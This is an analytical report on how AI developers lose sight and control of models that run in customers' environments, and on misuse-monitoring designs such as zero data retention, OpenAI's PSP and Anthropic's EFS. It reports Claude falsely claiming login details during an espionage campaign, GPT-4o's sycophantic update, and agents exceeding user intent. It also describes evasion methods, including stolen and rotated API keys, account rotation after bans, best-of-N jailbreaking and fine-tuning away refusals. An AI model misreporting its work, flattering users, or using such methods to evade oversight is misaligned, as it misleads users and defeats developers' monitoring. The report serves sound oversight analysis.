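# How AI developers lose sight and control of models that run in customers' environments

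## Where an AI model can run, and what its developer can see there

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer is the organisation that trains the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights until the model produces useful answers. To run the model, a computer, usually one with specialised chips, loads the weights and uses them to calculate a response to what a user has typed. In this report, "content" means users' prompts and the model's responses.

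Running a model does not change its weights. Changing them requires fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that the model writes better ones. Someone else might fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons.

Whoever operates the computer running a model can normally read the content, and whoever holds a readable copy of the weights can run and alter the model without anyone's permission. When a person chats with Claude on Anthropic's website, Anthropic is in both positions. But developers also sell models, or give them away, for use on machines that other organisations operate. Developers can see less of what happens on those machines and do less about it.

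### Six arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model. Customers send requests over a network to the developer's servers, where the weights stay. This can be true even when another company bills the customer. In May, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a service that lets customers reach Claude through their AWS accounts. The customer pays Amazon, but Anthropic hosts the model and processes the data outside AWS's security boundary.

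A cloud company can also host the model. AWS does so through Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers. The developer delivers its software, and AWS copies it into accounts that belong to the Bedrock team. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or responses.

The cloud company's machines can also be in the customer's own building. AWS and Anthropic announced on 2 December 2026 that companies would be able to run Claude in their own data centres for the first time, as reported in Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). The customer supplies floor space and electricity, while AWS supplies and administers the chips, networks, storage and software. The product, AWS AI Factories, was a year old by then. Amazon's launch announcement, *New AWS AI Factories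 transform customers’ existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments*, likens it to a private AWS region. TechTarget's *When to run AI on-premises vs. in the cloud* uses "on-premises" for hardware that a business owns, leases or directly controls, and that the business itself must secure and maintain. An AI Factory is on the customer's premises but doesn't fit that definition, because the customer does not run it.

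Other customers run the machines themselves but receive the weights encrypted. *Trust & Threat Model*, from the chip designer NVIDIA, describes one such design. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a policy on which software may load them. A separate key authority releases the decryption key only after the hardware has sent attestation, a signed report of the software that is running. The weights then become readable only inside a protected part of the machine. The customer decides who may use the model and what to log, but never holds readable weights. The developer has no access to the customer's systems or logs.

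An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network, so the developer hands over the model and somebody else installs it. The best documented case is Claude on the classified systems of the Pentagon, the US defence department, because Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up in court. AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals* relies on an Anthropic declaration to describe those systems as air-gapped and run by contractors. There is stronger evidence about what Anthropic can do there. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic's role is limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model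 in use.

Finally, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such models "open-weight" rather than "open source" because most releases leave out the training data and training process. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer that publishes open-weight models itself. It points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the regulation of open-weight models, makes the same point.

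### Five powers

A developer might have five powers, three of visibility and two of control. It may see the content, who uses the model, and whether anyone has altered it, for instance by fine-tuning it or switching off a safeguard. It may also block a use, by stopping a single request or closing an account, and it may repair the model or withdraw it altogether.

In the table, "(terms)" marks an entry that a contract or policy decides. Elsewhere the technology decides it.

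| Arrangement | See content | See who uses it | See alterations | Block a use | Repair or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts | Yes, though a contract may limit storage (terms) | The account holder, not always the people behind the account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud company hosts | Not on AWS at present (terms) | What the cloud company passes on (terms) | Only through the cloud company (terms) | The cloud company blocks; the developer can set conditions (terms) | Through the cloud company (terms) |
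| Cloud company operates machines on the customer's premises | No | What the cloud company passes on (terms) | Only through the cloud company (terms) | Through the cloud company (terms) | Through the cloud company (terms) |
| Customer runs encrypted weights | No, unless the customer shares it (terms) | No, unless the customer reports it (terms) | Yes, when the machine asks for the key | No single use, only the whole installation | Can withhold the key (terms on when); the customer must install a repair |
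| Air-gapped network | No | The buyer, not the users | No | No; a usage policy at most (terms) | No; can offer a replacement |
| Open weights | No | No | Only in altered copies that someone publishes | No; a licence at most (terms) | No recall; repairs reach those who adopt them |

The entries for machines on the customer's premises are partly inferred. AWS operates the equipment there much as it does in its own data centres, so it presumably controls accounts and updates there too. Amazon advertises that customers need no separate contract with the model's developer, so the developer has no obvious direct route to the customer.

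Even in the top row, the developer sees less than the table suggests. If an insurer builds a claims assistant on a hosted model, the developer sees requests from the insurer's account but may know little about the people making them or what happens to the answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US standards agency NIST, cites an earlier finding that developers do not know how their models are used unless the organisations deploying them monitor that use and share what they learn.

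Bedrock shows most clearly how much the terms can matter, because developers have no access to AWS's accounts but AWS can pass customers' content to them if the terms allow it. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* page described a setting that let AWS keep customers' content and share it with developers, and some models would not run without it. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that regulated companies and European organisations had chosen Bedrock because developers never saw their data there. Under the current version of the page, AWS does not share content with developers, and the setting still exists but no longer allows sharing.

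The developer can still set conditions. Anthropic's recent models Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 run on Bedrock only if the customer lets AWS keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days and have its staff review them where necessary. The older Claude Opus 4.8 has no such condition, and AWS keeps none of its prompts or responses. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS keeps only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged. AWS also grants exemptions to some customers, account by account, in coordination with the developer, which suggests that the developer learns at least those customers' names.

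A developer can have visibility into a model's use or control over it without having both. Suppose a bank runs an encrypted model in its own data centre and the developer discovers a serious flaw in that version. The developer cannot read any of the bank's prompts, but it can change its release policy so that the bank's machines are refused the key the next time they request it. This works only if the key authority carries out the developer's policy, and whether it also stops a copy already in memory depends on how the system is built. With open weights, a developer might learn exactly what went wrong from a detailed account of a criminal group using its model, but have no way to stop that copy.

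### Why customers want these arrangements

Confidentiality is the reason customers give most readily. Infobae reported that the customers Amazon cited when it announced Claude for AI Factories included Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes AI software for lawyers. Its co-chief executive, Daniel Bichuetti, said that law firms in Brazil have strict duties of secrecy and that many need client data to stay in their own data centres. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on small models that run on laptops and phones, cites European data-protection law, which restricts the transfer of health data outside the EU. A model on the hospital's own machines can process the records where they are. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) also cites HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and adds that a private server has predictable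 costs when use is steady.

Requiring that data stay in a particular country is different from requiring that the developer be unable to read it, although vendors tend to call both "sovereignty". Turkish banks have to keep their systems and data inside Turkey, and Gökhan Gökçay of Akbank gave this as the reason for the bank's interest in AI Factories. This rule does not by itself require that the developer be unable to read anything, and a developer with its own servers in Turkey might be able to satisfy it.

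It is unclear how many customers will follow through. The third organisation that Amazon cited was the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. Its head of cloud architecture, Fabiano Sanches, said only that the company was exploring the service and still weighing feasibility and cost, according to Infobae. Sanches sounds much more committed on AWS's product page. Customer quotations in a vendor's marketing are decent evidence of buyers' concerns, but they don't reliably show what those buyers have bought.

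Governments and armed forces have secrets that they will not send to an outside company on any terms, so they usually run models on isolated networks. They also worry that a developer could cut off their access, as do companies whose business depends on a model. This worry has some basis, since Anthropic has said that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. Few customers have such links, but a developer could cut off others in the same way.

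The Pentagon's official case against Anthropic included the same fear. In a March 2026 memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record that explained how Anthropic could do this. The fear makes sense when the developer hosts the model, but the evidence before the court indicated that Anthropic had already lost that power over this deployment.

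A law firm with a duty of secrecy is concerned with who can read its content, while a customer afraid of being cut off is concerned with who can block or withdraw the model. An AI Factory largely satisfies the law firm if, as AWS claims, its hardware keeps everyone out, including AWS. It does much less for the customer afraid of being cut off, because an outside company still operates the machines. That customer has more reason to download open weights. Infobae, citing the technology site TechCrunch, reported that more and more companies are doing so to avoid depending on a private laboratory.

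### Safeguards that travel and safeguards that stay behind

Developers protect their models against misuse with several layers of safeguards, and only some of them still work when a model runs in a customer's environment. Trained refusals do, because they are part of the weights. A model trained to decline certain requests will still decline them on a machine with no network connection. If the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, the resulting gaps in the model's knowledge will also remain.

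Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once weights are public, and that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. A well-meaning customer can also weaken it accidentally by fine-tuning on ordinary data. Filtering the training data holds up considerably better under attack, since fine-tuning cannot easily restore what the model never learned, but a user can still paste the missing information into the prompt. These weaknesses matter most for open weights. On Bedrock the customer never holds the weights, and in NVIDIA's design the customer cannot read them.

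Developers can also ship a model with classifiers, which are separate programs that check prompts and responses for signs of prohibited use. Anyone who holds readable weights can run the model without them, and Tse and colleagues expect them mainly to prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. Classifiers should be harder to remove when the weights are encrypted, because the developer can release the decryption key only to the complete package, including the classifier. Even if a classifier keeps running, the developer may not see its results. The Pentagon's version of Claude has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

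Most safeguards that depend on people and records do not move with the model into a customer's environment. These include checking who a customer is, reviewing accounts, investigating patterns of suspicious requests, and banning users. They require someone who can see the traffic over time and control access. Anthropic's usage policy still applied by contract on the Pentagon's networks, and it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But the court noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

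Sometimes another company does this work. On Bedrock, AWS runs the automated checks, emails customers to ask about suspected violations, and may suspend those who break the rules or fail to reply. Where the customer runs the machines, the customer would have to do this work using its own logs, and then decide whether to tell the developer anything. Rao and colleagues report, however, that such logs can contain personal data that the holder may not lawfully share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. At the workshops NIST held in 2025 to prepare the study, one participant asked how anyone could monitor a model in an air-gapped environment.

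## What a developer can detect and undo when it hosts the model

A developer that hosts its own model has all five powers, at least in part. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company uses them. Classifiers check conversations as they happen. If one flags a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's response, or stop Claude from answering. Staff can warn an account holder or close the account. Some misuse looks harmless one request at a time, so other software summarizes each interaction and then examines an account's summaries together. Investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity, and they follow social media and hacker forums for signs of abuse that the automated systems missed.

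Three events from 2025 and 2026 show what a developer would lose if its model ran on a customer's isolated servers instead.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a programming tool that lets Claude run commands and operate other software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the users belonged to a group that the company believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. They were using Claude to break into organisations' networks and sort through what they stole. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

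Anthropic writes that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Anthropic doesn't say which signal led to its detection or how long the campaign had been running by then, only that the attackers had gone unnoticed long enough to launch it.

Anthropic is more specific about the records that its investigators analysed afterwards. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, faster than any person could type. Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which indicated that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. From patterns like these, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The investigators could also see the results in some detail, and found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained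 login details that did not work.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and shared its findings with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems that might catch autonomous attacks earlier.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which held the records of what Claude had done, so outsiders would struggle to check the 80 to 90 percent figure or the number of targets. Still, the basic sequence of events is plausible, and some of it is unflattering to Anthropic, which had to admit that its product had helped spies break into several organisations.

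If the attackers had run Claude on servers that Anthropic had no access to, Anthropic would not have detected the campaign, and every later step depended on that detection. The servers could not have been fully air-gapped, because the attackers had to reach their targets over the internet, but they could have been online without sending anything to Anthropic. Some victims might have discovered the intrusions themselves, but they would have had little reason to suspect a particular model, and Anthropic would have had no account to close.

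### A faulty update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw this as a possible safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

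For two days OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours to keep the service stable. The faulty version reached users for about five days, including the roughly two days OpenAI took to remove it after understanding the problem.

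OpenAI had not caught the fault in its tests before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence, because people often like flattery. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company used similar ratings to judge the trial, which made the trial poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval.

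Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because the results were positive. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and said it would add sycophancy to its tests.

If the model had been running on a customer's isolated server, OpenAI could not itself have changed the system prompt or swapped the model. It could only have supplied the earlier version and asked the customer to install it.

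Isolation would have hindered detection less than in the espionage case, because a fault in a model tends to appear wherever that version runs. OpenAI could have learned about it from ChatGPT's users and warned the isolated customer. Misuse on a customer's server leaves no trace on the developer's servers.

The isolated customer would also have had an advantage, because it installs its own updates and could have avoided the faulty version by waiting a week. ChatGPT's users received the update automatically, and OpenAI, which thought the update was subtle, did not announce it in advance.

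### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order required it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

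The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN, 2026) describes the government's concern as a bypass that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

Anthropic disagreed. It tested less capable models, including one from OpenAI, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all of those it tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, and withdrawing the model from everyone was disproportionate. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government's case is hard to assess because its letter gave no specific details of its concern.

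Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic said it would restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, so the suspension had evidently affected those companies' customers too.

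If customers had been running the models on isolated servers, Anthropic could only have told them to shut the models down. Many would probably have obeyed, but Anthropic could not have forced them to or checked that they had. It would also have had to send each customer the new classifier and rely on them to install it.

Nationality might have been easier to deal with, because an employer can check the nationality of its own staff. A company with its own copy of the model could perhaps have excluded foreign nationals and let everyone else keep using it. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed internal controls of this kind.

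The settlement also relied on the developer being able to see what its users do. According to Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow*, which cites Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of any malicious activity. If a copy of the model ran on a customer's isolated servers, Anthropic could report only what the customer told it.

### What monitoring misses

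A developer misses a good deal even on its own servers. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

A developer that hosts a model can see which account sent a request, but it can't always tell who is using the account. Customers' software identifies itself with an API key, a secret code that it sends with each request, so anyone who steals the key looks like the customer who owns it. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys during a month of attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's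 software switched between keys so that its requests would blend in with the owners' requests.

Anthropic can also read a prompt without knowing who wrote it. It found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the requests contained companies' internal code and working login details, sent by people who thought they were using Kimi.

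In other cases the developer could see the account, but its safeguards still failed. Anthropic found three linked operations in which Chinese security bodies used Claude to monitor dissidents and people likely to file complaints against the authorities. It concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these operations. In one, Claude did what the users asked across many sessions without any intervention.

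Outsiders sometimes noticed problems first. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to someone mass-producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass. Such tips may be harder to act on when a customer runs the model, because the developer has no records to check.

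Closing an account may not stop a determined user either. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning as training material for their own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from the campaign between May and July 2026. In another case, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Bans still make misuse harder, and each new set of accounts gives investigators another chance to recognise the pattern, but they give a developer much less control than withdrawing a model does.

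A developer that hosts its model also sees only what happens on its own servers, which can be an advantage when misuse starts there. For example, people planning a propaganda campaign may use Claude to write the material before they publish it, so Anthropic can sometimes intervene before a social media company would notice. But once a campaign is live, Anthropic has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what became of it.

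A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered all three of the country's mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards. Officials could request an intelligence dossier on any phone number without showing a court order. Anthropic discovered the project because the consultant was writing the software with a hosted model, and it banned the account. But the finished platform ran entirely on the customer's premises and used a local model. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban disrupted the design work but did not affect the platform already in use.

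Nobody can tell from these cases what share of misuse a hosting developer catches, because Anthropic chose the most notable examples of what it had found and cannot count what it missed. Almost none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos. That could be because those models have stronger safeguards, because they were new or restricted, or because monitoring missed some misuse. The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 is partly meant to help Anthropic investigate safeguard bypasses.

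### The power to withdraw as a risk to customers

The June suspension was the most complete use of a developer's control in these events, and most of the people it affected had done nothing wrong. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people and apologised to customers for the disruption. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, Ashish Tandon, who runs the software company Indusface, complained that a technology people had paid for and were running in production "was revoked inside ninety minutes".

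Anthropic didn't want to withdraw the models, but it complied with the June order the same day, calling it a misunderstanding. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic itself would choose to disable Claude. The order raised a different problem for customers of a hosted model, because a government with authority over the developer can use the developer's control even when the developer objects. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) similarly concludes that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little warning.

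The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers agreed the shutdown was a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe needs to develop and operate its own capable models. That would protect customers from an American order, but a European company that hosted the models could still cut customers off, and a European government might be able to force it to.

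Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competitors to Mythos or Fable 5, and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. The threats would probably matter more than the contracts, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order, and a promise to its customers would not have released it from that order.

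A customer that avoided the risk by running a downloaded model would have to watch for misuse itself, and find and repair faults like GPT-4o's without the developer's direct help. It would also depend on someone continuing to publish good models, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights.

Many European businesses seem willing to accept the risk. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS said that most were putting productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty, although they were growing more concerned about sovereignty. Musiani spoke while the models were still unavailable, so it was too early to know whether the shutdown would change what companies bought.

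## Misuse monitoring with logs that the customer keeps

To find a campaign like the espionage operation of September 2025, a developer needs records of what its users have been doing. Many business customers have contracts that stop the developer from keeping those records. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each responded by building a system in which the customer stores the logs and software automatically searches them for misuse.

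### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), which customers have to apply for, a developer doesn't store requests or responses. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. For customers with ZDR, it leaves this content out of the logs.

Both companies run classifiers on each request, even for customers with ZDR. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results so that it can enforce its usage policy. According to its *API and data retention*, Anthropic may also keep these customers' flagged prompts and responses for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

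Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the practical reasons regulated companies wanted ZDR. A company that lets a new vendor store its data has to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Many regulated companies must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety.

The drawback is that the developer has to judge each request separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary security work, but together they might point to an attack.

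### The 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. These now include versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and responses on every platform that offers these models. On Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the records stay with the cloud company. Nothing changed for individual subscribers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

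Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Other attacks continue over many sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic also wanted to catch people using credentials stolen from its business customers.

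This is a good argument for keeping records for some time, but it doesn't establish how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never claimed detection required 30 days in particular.

Only a small group of approved Anthropic staff could open a recorded conversation, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. This was little help to customers whose rules required the reviewer to be one of their own employees. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, a Bloomberg article, that customers complained on social media. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but wrote that it was essential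 for detecting sophisticated attacks.

### Two alternatives in two weeks

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August, its post *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which would let customers keep ZDR while automated systems looked for patterns across related requests. The post noted that some recent deployments had required customers to let their AI provider retain sensitive content, but it did not name Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

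Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. EFS would keep the 30 days of records, but in the customer's own cloud storage. The announcement came 13 days after OpenAI's, so competition may have affected the timing, but it probably didn't shape the design, because Anthropic had already worked on that with more than 100 customers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months discussing who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data.

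EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until it was. For almost twelve weeks, these customers could use some of Anthropic's most capable models without the retention that the company had called essential in August. Anthropic said it did this to make the transition smooth. Perhaps it also thought that these customers were unlikely to cause trouble, or perhaps it needed their business.

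EFS has been in public beta since 23 November. Eligible customers can use it if they buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through AWS or Google Cloud, and Anthropic says support for Microsoft Foundry is coming soon. OpenAI began introducing PSP in phases on 22 September, and its documentation now refers customers to the technical white paper that the company had promised.

### How the two systems work

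The table compares Anthropic's original rule with the two newer systems. The last row follows mostly from who hosts the model.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| What the records cover | All prompts and responses | Flagged exchanges and a sample of others | All prompts and responses |
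| Who receives alerts | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without content |
| Whose staff review flagged content | Anthropic's or the cloud company's | The customer's | The customer's |
| Who can suspend an account | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI | Anthropic or the cloud company |

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, describes what happens when a customer, such as a bank, uses an OpenAI model under ZDR with PSP. A classifier checks each exchange. If it refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and saves them to the bank's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete it sooner.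 OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy. If the bank adds its own encryption key, OpenAI cannot open the record with only its own key.

Automated systems then look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find a risk, the bank gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate using its own records, and can show OpenAI some of the content if it wants to appeal.

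In August, OpenAI was also developing a version for customers who prefer not to run the storage themselves. OpenAI would store the encrypted content, and the customer would control the keys.

EFS keeps more data. According to Metz, customers must retain their prompts and responses for 30 days, and Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the encrypted records can include the model's reasoning. The records are in the customer's storage and encrypted with its keys, but its staff cannot read them directly. One possible reason is that Anthropic doesn't want to reveal Claude's reasoning, which operators affiliated with Alibaba had worked hard to collect.

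Monitoring software scans the records for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also checks for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans. He did not say how often the scans run or how much traffic each one covers.

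It is also not entirely clear who operates the detection. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates it, and the data never leaves that company's environment. But Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, said that the bank keeps its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". He may have been describing the service that customers buy directly from Anthropic.

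If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The report contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations, but none of their text, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic gives the customer's security team seven calendar days to review the conversations and report back. The team cannot read the encrypted records directly, so it presumably has to keep its own readable copy.

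With EFS, customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, use their own encryption keys and have review fully automated. A company might store its own records but still let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations, if it lacks a security team that can review them.

EFS does not cover all of Claude's features. Customers using EFS cannot run large batches of requests or use Anthropic's hosted agent service. They can still upload files or have Claude run code on Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic keeps that data under its usual policies. A company that signed up for EFS might wrongly assume that Anthropic keeps none of its data. Workspaces set up for health data under HIPAA cannot use EFS, although healthcare companies helped to design it.

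### What Anthropic learns

In September, Anthropic said that flags would go directly to customers and did not mention receiving any itself. OpenAI had already said that it would receive each alert's category and severity. Anthropic therefore seemed to be giving up more visibility than OpenAI, which would have been odd given Anthropic's earlier insistence on retention.

Turow clarified in November that Anthropic also receives an alert, although it cannot see the conversations behind it. Abdullahi similarly reports that Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata" and the customer's own account of what happened. Neither says whether Anthropic's alert includes everything in the Safety Case. It is also unclear how much Anthropic receives from Bedrock, where AWS runs the monitoring.

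In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the vendor to keep the alert and leave the case material with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic has since largely moved to OpenAI's position, though the two companies still differ over how much the customer has to record.

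Customers have to trust that the developer's software does only what the developer says. Gogia thought the architecture was entirely feasible and that the difficulty would be verifying it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that hardware protections and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds systems with these protections. OpenAI is testing one of them, Private Inference, which would hide content from the company even while its model processes it.

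### Why it matters which requests the software can connect

An invented example shows how much a developer gains from looking at a user's requests together. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is planning a cyberattack. Such a user sends 40 requests, and attackers are 1.2 times as likely as honest users to send each one. One request might be a question about how a company's remote-access software works, which attackers ask slightly more often than other people do.

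One such request is almost worthless as evidence. It raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.012%, and no sensible classifier would flag it. But if the requests are independent, their ratios multiply:

1.2⁴⁰ ≈ 1,470

The probability that this user is an attacker is then 1,470 / (1,470 + 9,999), or about 13%. That is a good reason to investigate, even though each of the forty requests looked harmless on its own.

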